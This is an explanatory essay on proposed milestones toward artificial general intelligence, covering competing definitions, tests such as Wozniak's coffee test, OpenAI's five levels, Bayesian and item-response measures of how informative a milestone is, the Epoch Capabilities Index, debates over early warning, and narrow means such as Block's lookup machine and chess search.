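# Milestones on the way to general AI, and how well they measure progress

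## What counts as a milestone toward general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most or all kinds of cognitive task. A narrow system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example of a narrow system is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Watson, the IBM question-answering system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, would also have needed reprogramming for insurance or call-centre work.

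Because nobody can observe generality directly, researchers and companies have named particular achievements that would show general AI is near or already here, such as holding a conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earning a degree, doing a job, or discovering something new. An achievement proposed for this purpose is a milestone.

In the 2024 Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls that the term AGI became popular around the turn of the century among computer scientists who thought their field had settled for machines like Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI then, remembers the label as a put-down of everyone else's research, and she points out that "narrow" goals such as game playing later helped advance machine intelligence. If she is right,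 a narrow success can be real progress without being much evidence of generality.

### Three definitions and one set of facts

The earliest known use of the term is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud used it for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or copy the brain, so long as they could replace people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound broader than it was.

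OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The third definition, from Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is cognitive. It lists ten mental faculties in which an AGI should match people, including perception, memory, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and steering one's own thinking). The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues consider a system to have a significant weakness if it falls below the sample's median on even one faculty.

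People who agree on what a language model can do may still disagree on how close it is to general AI, because they use different definitions. Suppose a model drafts contracts, writes software and explains chemistry better than most adults, but learns nothing from one day to the next and has no body. Under Gubrud's definition, it might be close, depending on how many posts in a factory or a headquarters it could fill. Under OpenAI's charter, the answer depends first on whether physical work counts. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, suspect that OpenAI does not intend it to, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They also note that economic value implies deployment, so a capable system that the law keeps out of hospitals might never qualify. Under the cognitive definition, the model fails because it does not learn, regardless of its other skills.

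After OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its model Astra might amount to AGI, Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI had met some older definitions of AGI years earlier but still lacked faculties that other definitions required. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach disagree about whether AGI has arrived, but neither relies on a contested test result. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI to the first language models because the range of things people can ask of them is open-ended. Bach, who helped build up AGI research, answers that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the entire internet first.

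Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two scales, breadth and performance. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but, in Musser's phrase, "barely articulate". Agüera y Arcas requires only breadth. Morris and colleagues require both, and in 2023 they rated the same generation of models "Emerging", the lowest of their five levels of AGI. The next level, "Competent", requires at least the median performance of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks.

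### Definitions, benchmarks and dates

A definition states what AGI is, while a milestone is only a sign of it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field's claims, defines AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, and proposes five tasks to gauge it: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues accept that failing some of these tasks might show that a system is not an AGI, but they doubt that passing all five would show that it is one.

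A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The bar exam has served as one. A score on a benchmark becomes a milestone only when someone decides what reaching that score means.

The date forecast for an achievement is separate from the milestone itself. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. That deadline passed in 1985, but the achievement he named can still serve as a milestone, and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed a version of it without the deadline in 2005.

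### The main candidates

Some candidate milestones did not begin as tests. Discovery is a level on an internal OpenAI scale, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) quotes from a company document. For devising methods, the closest early statement is a definition of AGI that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. It is a weaker criterion, because learning to solve an unfamiliar problem is less demanding than inventing a method that others can use.

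No single person or group proposed the automation of AI research as a milestone, and people disagree about whether it would come before or after general AI. Gubrud described machines improving themselves after they had reached human-level knowledge and reasoning. *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes systems short of AGI automating much of AI research, which might bring AGI sooner.

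| Kind | Proposer | Year | What counts as passing | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Alan Turing | 1950 | A human judge, exchanging text, cannot tell the machine from a person | Morris and colleagues |
| Household competence | Steve Wozniak | 2007 | A robot walks into an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee | Adams and colleagues |
| Education | Ben Goertzel | 2012 | A robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns the degree | Adams and colleagues, in a high-school version |
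| Employment | Nils Nilsson | 2005 | Systems that can learn and be taught do most of the tasks people perform for pay | Adams and colleagues |
| Profit | Mustafa Suleyman | 2023 | An AI turns $100,000 into $1 million over several months | Morris and colleagues |
| Scientific discovery | OpenAI | 2024 | AI can aid in invention | Axios |
| Devising methods | Goertzel and Pennachin | 2007 | A system learns to solve problems it did not know about when its makers built it | Burnell and colleagues |
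| AI research | No single proposer | 2025 (METR's wording) | AI systems do a substantial part of finding and implementing improvements to AI | METR |

### The coffee test and the robot student

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted in an interview that any robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues date the interview to 2007, Morris and colleagues to 2010. Adams and colleagues turned his doubt into a test protocol. The robot starts outside the door of an ordinary home whose owner has agreed to the test but has no link to the builders and no special knowledge of robots. It must knock or ring, explain itself, find the kitchen, locate the equipment, make the coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The detailed requirements include recognising that it has knocked at the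 wrong door, and working out that a drip pot can be used without its top but a percolator cannot.

The roadmap's twelve contributors thought the coffee-making test would be extremely difficult to cheat on. A builder could store a database of every coffee maker ever sold, but not the arm movements needed to use each one in every cramped kitchen. It would be more practical to build a robot that learns household chores in general. They thought a ten-year-old could make coffee in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice.

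Robots have since done the easiest part of the coffee test, making coffee at the counter. In January 2024, Figure AI showed its humanoid, Figure 01, working a Keurig machine after learning from video demonstrations. In 2025, researchers at the University of Edinburgh published ELLMER, a system that lets a robotic arm take a verbal request, analyse its surroundings and make coffee, adjusting to obstacles. Both fall far short of the full test, because a pod machine removes most of the steps and an arm cannot ring a doorbell and go looking for the kitchen. There appears to be no public record of a robot completing the whole sequence in a stranger's home, so the test remains open in late 2026.

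Goertzel's robot student test has fared differently, because software can attempt the written part without a robot. The roadmap, which Goertzel co-wrote, describes in detail a similar test that takes place in a real high school. The AI appears as an avatar in a virtual classroom on a big screen, and hidden staff may handle speech and gesture recognition for it. Examiners look at both how it approaches problems and whether it solves them. They survey its classmates about its social conduct and can measure whether its presence changes how much the other students learn.

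Exam scores measure very little of that. Mitchell objects that the SAT and the bar exam, when used to test machines, fail to distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. The classroom version now has the same problem. In one of the roadmap's sample tasks, the student starts from a few basic concepts, such as number and variable, and advances through a textbook using the techniques it describes. A language model already trained on many algebra books cannot show that kind of progress, and nobody could tell from a good mark whether it learned the material in class. A fair trial would need a course that was absent from the training data. No machine is known to have earned a degree on Goertzel's terms.

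### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI showed its employees a five-level scale of progress on 9 July 2024. Level 1 is chatbots, which can converse. Level 2 is reasoners, which solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate. Level 3 is agents, which can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. Level 4 is innovators, which help with invention, and level 5 is AI that does the work of a whole organization. The company placed itself at level 1 and close to level 2, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Quartz reported that executives could revise the levels after feedback from staff, investors and the board.

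Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI falls on the scale. None of the five levels is called AGI. Level 5 exceeds what any single person can do, so human-level AI presumably falls below it.

OpenAI's scale ranks discovery above agency, presumably because a scientist plans, runs and corrects work over months, so a machine that makes discoveries should first be able to work unsupervised for days. That fits much of laboratory science, but it fits less well where a short search can produce an answer that others can check. If narrow systems count, the order had already failed when OpenAI drew up its levels. Morris and colleagues' table had by then listed AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, as "Superhuman Narrow AI". AlphaFold can reasonably be said to aid invention, yet it cannot act as an agent.

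Whether a general-purpose system reaches level 4 depends on how the level is worded. Axios describes it as AI that can "aid in invention", while PYMNTS describes it as AI that can develop innovations. Goertzel told Musser in September 2026 that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. An assistant like that fits the Axios description but not the PYMNTS one. The published wording also doesn't require an innovator to be a competent agent. How long a system can work unsupervised is separate from how original its results are, and Morris and colleagues put autonomy on its own scale for a similar reason.

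### A landscape instead of a road

Adams and colleagues had avoided this difficulty by not putting their milestones in a single order. Their roadmap grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, where the participants found that they had neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed destination. A technology roadmap normally shows one line of steps between the two, but they first mapped the terrain and then placed milestones across it, with several possible routes between them.

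The map has two axes, both from child psychology. One follows Jean Piaget's stages of individual development, from the infant's sensing and grasping to the adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how a child learns through other people and the tools of its culture. The roadmap places scenarios across this map, including learning unfamiliar video games, preschool, reading, school and the coffee test, with Nilsson's employment goal at the far corner.

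The milestones are deliberately unordered, because any fixed sequence would have favoured one camp of researchers. Those in developmental robotics expected perception and movement to come first and language later, while those who worked with formal logic preferred to start from language and inference. Later events have supported that choice. Language models became fluent while robots still struggled with laundry and doorknobs, nearly the reverse of how a child develops.

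The roadmap offers a rough measure. A system that performed well on tasks covering 25 per cent of the listed competencies, in several scenarios, would represent interesting progress; 50 per cent would be very substantial progress, and 90 per cent would mean the goal was almost reached. This measure treats the competencies as equally hard, but the last tenth could easily take longer than the rest. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the approach gives no rigorous percentage of the distance covered.

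They also worried about what they called the "big switch statement", in which a builder writes a separate specialised program for each task on the list and adds a simple selector to choose among them. Their remedy was to set a few dozen related, fairly broad tasks in a setting the builder could not know beforehand, such as an arbitrary preschool or textbook.

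## What makes a milestone informative

Suppose a builder wrote a separate program for each task on the roadmap's list, and every program passed. The collection would not be a general system, but it could still bring the field closer to AGI, depending on how the builder did it. A new technique that let one engineer write each program in an afternoon would be a large advance, whereas little would have changed if each program had taken a team five years.

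A milestone can show progress in AI without showing that a system is general, though people often confuse the two. DQN, a learning program that DeepMind published in 2015, reached human-level play on many Atari video games, but DeepMind trained a fresh copy for each game, which made it poor evidence of a general system. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, still counts it as impressive progress, because nobody adjusted the program's settings for each game or helped it pick out the important features of the screen. His rule is that, other things being equal, a performance demonstrates less AI progress the more human input it needed. A result also represents more progress if a non-expert can get it from the system than if only a graduate student could set the system up.

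Brundage also warns against adding up the successes of separate systems. A program that handles language well and another that sees well do not together automate a customer service job that needs both skills, because someone would still have to combine them in one agent. Large models that take in both text and images have since closed much of that gap. Similarly, a robot that can handle objects and a language model that knows how to make coffee do not together amount to a robot that can make coffee.

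How informative a milestone is depends on when it was reached as well as how. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recalls that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly projected that one would pass Kasparov's level in 1997. Anyone who had trusted that projection learned almost nothing about the distance to AGI from Deep Blue's victory, because it happened when they expected.

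### The likelihood ratio

How much reaching or missing a milestone should change one's belief, on either question, is the milestone's discrimination. Bayes' theorem gives a way to put a number on it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. To update a belief, one expresses it as odds and multiplies by the ratio:

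new odds = old odds × P(result if the system is general) / P(result if it is narrow)

In an invented example, an observer gives a new system a 10 per cent chance of being general, as if it were drawn at random from 100 general systems and 900 narrow ones. General systems pass the first milestone with probability 0.9, and narrow ones with probability 0.6. So 90 general systems and 540 narrow ones pass, and a system that passes has a 90 in 630 chance of being general, or about 14 per cent. General systems are just as likely to pass the second milestone, but narrow ones pass with probability 0.03. Only 27 narrow systems then pass along with the 90 general ones, so passing it raises the chance from 10 per cent to about 77 per cent.

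| Invented milestone | General system passes | Narrow system passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Easy only for a general system | 0.9 | 0.03 | 30 | 77% | 1% |
| Hard for both | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 53% | 7% |

A failure on the first milestone cuts the belief from 10 per cent to about 3, a much larger change in the odds than a pass produces. Morris and colleagues judged that failing Marcus's five tasks would also be more informative than passing them. In the third row, a pass changes the odds more than a failure does. Failing a task that most general systems would also fail means little, just as nobody doubts a neighbour's intelligence because she has never published a theorem. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't make a milestone informative, and the strength of a pass as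 evidence depends on how rarely a narrow system would manage one.

The same arithmetic works for the question about the field, but with different hypotheses, such as "AGI will arrive within ten years" and "it will take longer". A milestone's two ratios can differ greatly. DQN's ratio, for example, would be close to 1 for the system and well above 1 for the field.

The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to estimate how probable each hypothesis makes the result. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, points out that in textbook examples, such as a patient who may have a disease, anyone can work out what each hypothesis predicts. With theories about how AGI will arrive, even the people who proposed the leading ones often cannot reason from a rival's theory. Chess shows how wrong the estimate can be. Allen Newell,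 Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. A reader who agreed would have put a narrow system's chance of success near 0.03, and Deep Blue showed that with enough engineering it was near 1. Writing the estimate down before the result is known stops people from adjusting it afterwards to suit their views, though it doesn't make the estimate right.

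### Two successes by one method

An observer can multiply the likelihood ratios of two milestones if the milestones are independent among general systems and among narrow ones. If general systems pass each milestone with probability 0.9 and narrow ones with probability 0.15, each milestone alone has a likelihood ratio of 6. The first pass then raises the observer's probability that the system is general from 10 to 40 per cent. If the second milestone were independent of the first, passing it would raise that probability to 80 per cent.

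But suppose the system passed both exams by the same method, such as absorbing a huge number of worked exam questions. A narrow system that passed the first exam that way will probably pass the second as well. If its chance of passing the second, given that it passed the first, is 0.9, the same as a general system's, then the second ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 40 per cent. If the narrow system's chance is 0.6 instead, the belief rises to 50 per cent. We therefore always need to estimate the probability of the second success given the first, under each hypothesis.

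The further apart two tasks are, the harder it is to name a narrow method that covers both, although even quite different abilities correlate in people. For a system that has passed the bar exam, passing a medical licensing exam therefore adds much less evidence of general ability than running a kitchen would.

### Item response theory

The likelihood ratio above treats generality as yes or no, but abilities come in degrees, and a test can be informative at one level of ability and useless at another. Psychologists who design exams describe this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Researchers now widely apply psychometric methods to AI, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that these methods do not apply to AI progress. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* gives the reason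 for using them: a model's average accuracy on a dataset reveals little about why it succeeds or how its abilities carry over to other tasks, while item response theory can separate ability from test difficulty.

In a common version, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the probability rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. The amount that one answer reveals about ability, which statisticians call information, is

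information = a²P(1 − P)

With a slope of 2, a question's information is 1 when the test-taker's ability equals the question's difficulty. It falls to 0.42 when ability is one unit higher, to 0.07 at two units, and to about 0.01 at three units, where the test-taker gets 99.75 per cent of such questions right.

Information adds up over questions, and the uncertainty in an estimate of ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. A hundred questions at a system's own level give an uncertainty of about 0.1 units, but for a system three units above them the uncertainty is about one unit. A test is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum and it no longer separates them. Out of 1,000 questions of the same difficulty, a system three units above them would miss two or three, and one four units above would usually miss none. A few mistakes in the answer key would hide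 that difference.

Because the curve is symmetrical, a test that is far too hard is as uninformative as one that is far too easy. GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, yet both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

In these terms, a milestone is a test with one question. If one system is a unit below the question's difficulty and another is a unit above, then with a slope of 2 the more capable system is 7.4 times as likely to pass. If both systems move up by four units, the ratio falls to 1.002. A milestone that would have been striking in 2019 can therefore be nearly worthless in 2026, even if no one has cheated. Designers of longer tests can give up some precision to cover a wider range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, another LessWrong essay, explains that 1,000 questions of equal difficulty measure precisely within a narrow band,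 while 1,000 of mixed difficulty cover a wide band with more noise.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. No single test covers the whole range from the language models of 2023 to those of late 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many tests into one scale, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that the score of a model m on a benchmark b follows the same S-shaped curve:

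score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A computer estimates these values by searching for the ones that best reproduce the available scores. The first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. If models X and Y share one benchmark, and Y and Z share another, the overlaps place X relative to Z.

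The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles that need common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, which correspond to expected WinoGrande scores of about 83 and 93 per cent. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, including saturated ones that Epoch AI keeps to extend the series back in time, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a recent change of statistical model that gives better-justified uncertainty ranges.

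Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had led in September with 166. The new record is above the earlier trend, which was already steep. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before answering) appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that ability. Because scores rise so quickly, leads are short. According to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page, Google's model ranked first of 147 on its release in November 2025, with 153, and has since fallen to 55th of 240.

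Small differences in score deserve little weight. Epoch's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro ran from about 152 to 158, a spread equal to nearly half a year of progress at the recent rate. The scores also don't support percentage comparisons. A model that scores 174 is not 16 per cent more capable than one that scores 150. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the same warning about ability estimates in general, noting that a model with ability 1.8 is not twice as able as one with 0.9.

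A single number also doesn't show how a model's abilities vary by subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks Astra's overall score of 166 down into 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. Ho and colleagues had already found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. They also found a version of the double-counting problem. The method uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight without adding evidence. Developers can also train for the tests, which inflates some scores.

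The index is better than a single benchmark for judging generality because a highly specialised model may score low on it, however good the model is in its own field. But the index only covers what its benchmarks test, which *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, lists as coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. A model loses no points directly for forgetting everything between conversations.

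The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also has no point that marks human level. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to place people and models on the same scale, but some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so one difficulty number cannot describe both. METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes half the time, is easier to interpret. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the ECI can combine many more benchmarks because it is not tied to an outside measure like human working time, but the result means less on its own. The ECI can therefore show which model is ahead and whether progress is speeding up, but it does not measure the remaining distance to AGI.

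### The dispute over early warning

An index describes existing models. Governments and companies also want to know what future models will be able to do, but researchers disagree about whether any milestone can predict this.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone (2021) think some milestones can give early warning of major advances in AI. In *Artificial Canaries*, they name these milestones after the birds that miners carried to detect bad air. Their method starts with choosing an event to anticipate, such as the arrival of human-level AI. Experts then list the capabilities that present systems lack and would need, and draw arrows from each capability to the others it would help make possible. The canaries are the capabilities with many outgoing arrows, because progress on one of them should lead to progress on many others. One example is flexible memory, the ability to store information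 in a form that the system can later retrieve and revise. It would help a system learn continuously and plan when rewards come long after actions.

A map with arrows showing which capabilities lead to others improves on a plain list of milestones, because it gives a reason to watch one item more closely than another. But the arrows record only what experts believe about a process nobody has yet seen completed. The developmental roboticists at the 2009 workshop would have drawn arrows from movement to language, and a government relying on their map would have been watching for progress in robot hands when language models arrived. The method is easiest to defend if its users collect maps from rival camps, watch the capabilities that are important on most of them, and redraw the maps when something arrives out of order. Canaries then have a modest but practical use as reasons to investigate.

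Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that warning signs would not have the effect people expect. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when a student sat with two actors who ignored it. In Yudkowsky's account, a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected the signs of AGI to be like the smoke, always open to some innocent explanation. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions in passing a claimed machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and even that leaves room for such an explanation.

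He added that experts are poor judges of which advances are close. At a conference, he asked a panel to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. One panellist chose a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Language models passed 90 per cent in 2019. WinoGrande, which Ho and colleagues use as the zero point of their scale, is a larger and harder set of the same kind of puzzle.

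No statistical test yet gives reliable warning of a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Ho and colleagues built a test for accelerations in the best capability scores and tried it on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations without an acceleration. Even if the test never missed a real acceleration, a detection would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6, enough to raise the probability of an acceleration from 10 per cent to 23 per cent. On the real data, they found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just under their threshold of 2. They published that result at the end of 2025, about 20 months after the acceleration.

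The best reply to Yudkowsky is that people can agree on an alarm beforehand. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, recommends concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. If everyone has accepted a trigger in advance, people can respond to it without the embarrassment of being the first to react, as they can with a fire alarm. This answers the point about embarrassment better than the point about ambiguity, since people can still argue over whether a system really worked on its own.

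A purely numerical trigger would leave less to argue about, but it can miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value. Zvi also observes that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because almost all the gains in that period came from later stages of training. A trigger based on perplexity would not have gone off between those models, even though the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 alone equalled nearly two years of progress at the usual rate on Ho and colleagues' scale.

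The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the more basic objection that early successes need not lie on the way to the goal at all. His *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) uses the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term for the mistake of assuming that a first success begins a continuous path to the goal, so that any improvement, however small, counts as progress toward it. Dreyfus had made the same point in the 1960s with the example of a man who climbs a tree and claims to be getting closer to the moon. Early success is about as probable on a path that stops as on one that continues, because both have easy first steps, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

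Even if that logic is accepted, the ratio for the later steps can be disputed. A dead end should eventually show up as performance that levels off or successes that stay within one family of tasks. Ho and colleagues' statistical model contains no assumption about time, yet the best capability scores it produces rise in roughly a straight line, and one number per AI model accounts for about 70 per cent of the variation in scores on the benchmarks with the most data. Progress has also reached work that an earlier leading model almost completely failed to do. When Gemini 3 Pro topped the ECI, it scored 1 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. Epoch AI now lists a best score of 41 per cent.

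Dreyfus could answer that all these tests measure work at a computer, and that steady progress on them may still stop short of general intelligence. His own predictions have fared worse. He argued that a machine without a body and a human upbringing could not cope with ordinary language, but language models do so every day. But he aimed that argument chiefly at programs built from explicit rules, so a defender can say that the field replaced the approach he criticized with one that gets further but may still fall short of general intelligence.

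## How a milestone can be reached by narrow means

People have often underestimated how likely a narrow system was to reach a milestone, usually because they overlooked some narrow means, a way of reaching it that does not need general capability. Some critics go further and say that reaching a milestone never shows how a system did it.

A milestone specifies a result, such as winning a chess match or convincing a judge in conversation, but not the method. Different mechanisms can produce the same result, so the result does not identify the mechanism. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) says it is the fallacy of affirming the consequent to conclude that a system is general because it passed a test that a general system would pass. He compares this to a raid on a cookie jar, where the missing cookies do not show who took them.

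The objection is logically correct, but it would also rule out most of science and medicine. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash also reasons from an effect to a cause, and this is justified because few other illnesses produce that rash. Success on a milestone is evidence of the same kind, and the likelihood ratio measures its strength.

Roitblat still has a practical point. To judge how likely a narrow system was to pass, an observer has to think of every narrow means, and it is easy to miss some. If there are n independent ones, and the i-th works with probability qᵢ, then

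P(pass | narrow) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

Suppose a milestone can be reached by four narrow methods, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of working, and a general system would have a 90 per cent chance of passing. An observer who has thought of only one of the methods will calculate a likelihood ratio of 9, meaning that a general system is 9 times as likely to pass as a narrow one. With all four methods, the chance that at least one works is 34 per cent, and the ratio is 2.6.

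Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do across many tasks, so the mechanism behind a success matters mainly for what it implies about performance on other tasks. An observer who suspects narrow means can also test for them by giving the system a task on which those means would fail. Roitblat calls for experiments of this kind, although he also writes that benchmarks have no value for inferring the cause of a success.

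### Block's lookup machine

The most extreme narrow means is a machine that only looks up answers. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", mentioned the idea in passing in 1956, and the philosopher Ned Block worked it out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour, keeping only those in which one side's replies all make sense. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might write down whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence, and so on.

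This machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, yet Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own intelligence because the moves come from the grandmasters.

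Block would accept as intelligent both Martians whose brains processed information quite differently from ours and a machine that solved problems with its own means of learning. He claims only that at least one kind of process, retrieving stored replies, does not count as intelligence, however good the replies are.

The obvious objection is the size of the list. Block himself considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of 100 sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, turned the objection round and calculated the longest conversation that such a machine could cover:

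t = log₂(αr³) / β

Here r is the radius of the machine's memory, α is the number of bits that fit in a sphere of radius one, and β is the rate at which conversation produces information. Shieber puts β at about 17 bits per second, assuming 200 words a minute and five bits a word. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Even with one bit in every Planck volume, which is vastly smaller than an atom, a memory as large as the universe would be enough for only 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times as wide would add about half a second. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, most of a universe-sized memory would be too far away to use in time, which lowers the limit to 27 seconds. A more ordinary machine, a mile in radius with a terabit in each cubic centimetre, would have enough memory for less than six seconds.

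Block had answered in advance that his machine need only be logically possible. That is enough for his purpose, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and one imaginable counterexample refutes a definition. Shieber was asking whether a real machine that passed would deserve to be called intelligent, and a mechanism that cannot exist cannot explain a real machine's success. Both conclusions can be true, but Shieber's is the relevant one for milestones. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is correct, a sufficiently searching conversation could in principle reveal the fault.

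But Shieber's calculation rules out only the pure table. Block also suggested a hybrid that would combine a small store of conversations with a bag of tricks and aim only to do as well as most people. That standard is not very high, because most people misread questions, ramble and get bored. No physical limit rules out the hybrid, and the successes that have proved forecasters wrong look more like it than like the table.

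### Chess and special-purpose search

Newell, Shaw and Simon had human players in mind when they expected a chess machine to reach the core of human intellect. In 1973 Newell listed what the game involves, including planning, evaluation, redefining the situation and several kinds of learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet quotes the list and agrees with it as applied to human players. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would take general intelligence.

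A program can play chess without nearly everything on Newell's list. It treats the game as a tree, with the present position at the root and a branch for every legal move. It looks a fixed number of moves ahead and uses a formula to score the position at the end of each branch, based on factors such as the pieces left and the safety of the king. It then works backwards through the tree using a procedure called minimax, selecting the move with the highest score at its own turns and the move with the lowest score at its opponent's.

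With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking three moves ahead for each side means examining 30⁶ positions, or 729 million. The program can skip many of them. Once it finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it can ignore the other replies to that move. If it considers moves in the best order, it examines only about 54,000 positions and still makes the same choice.

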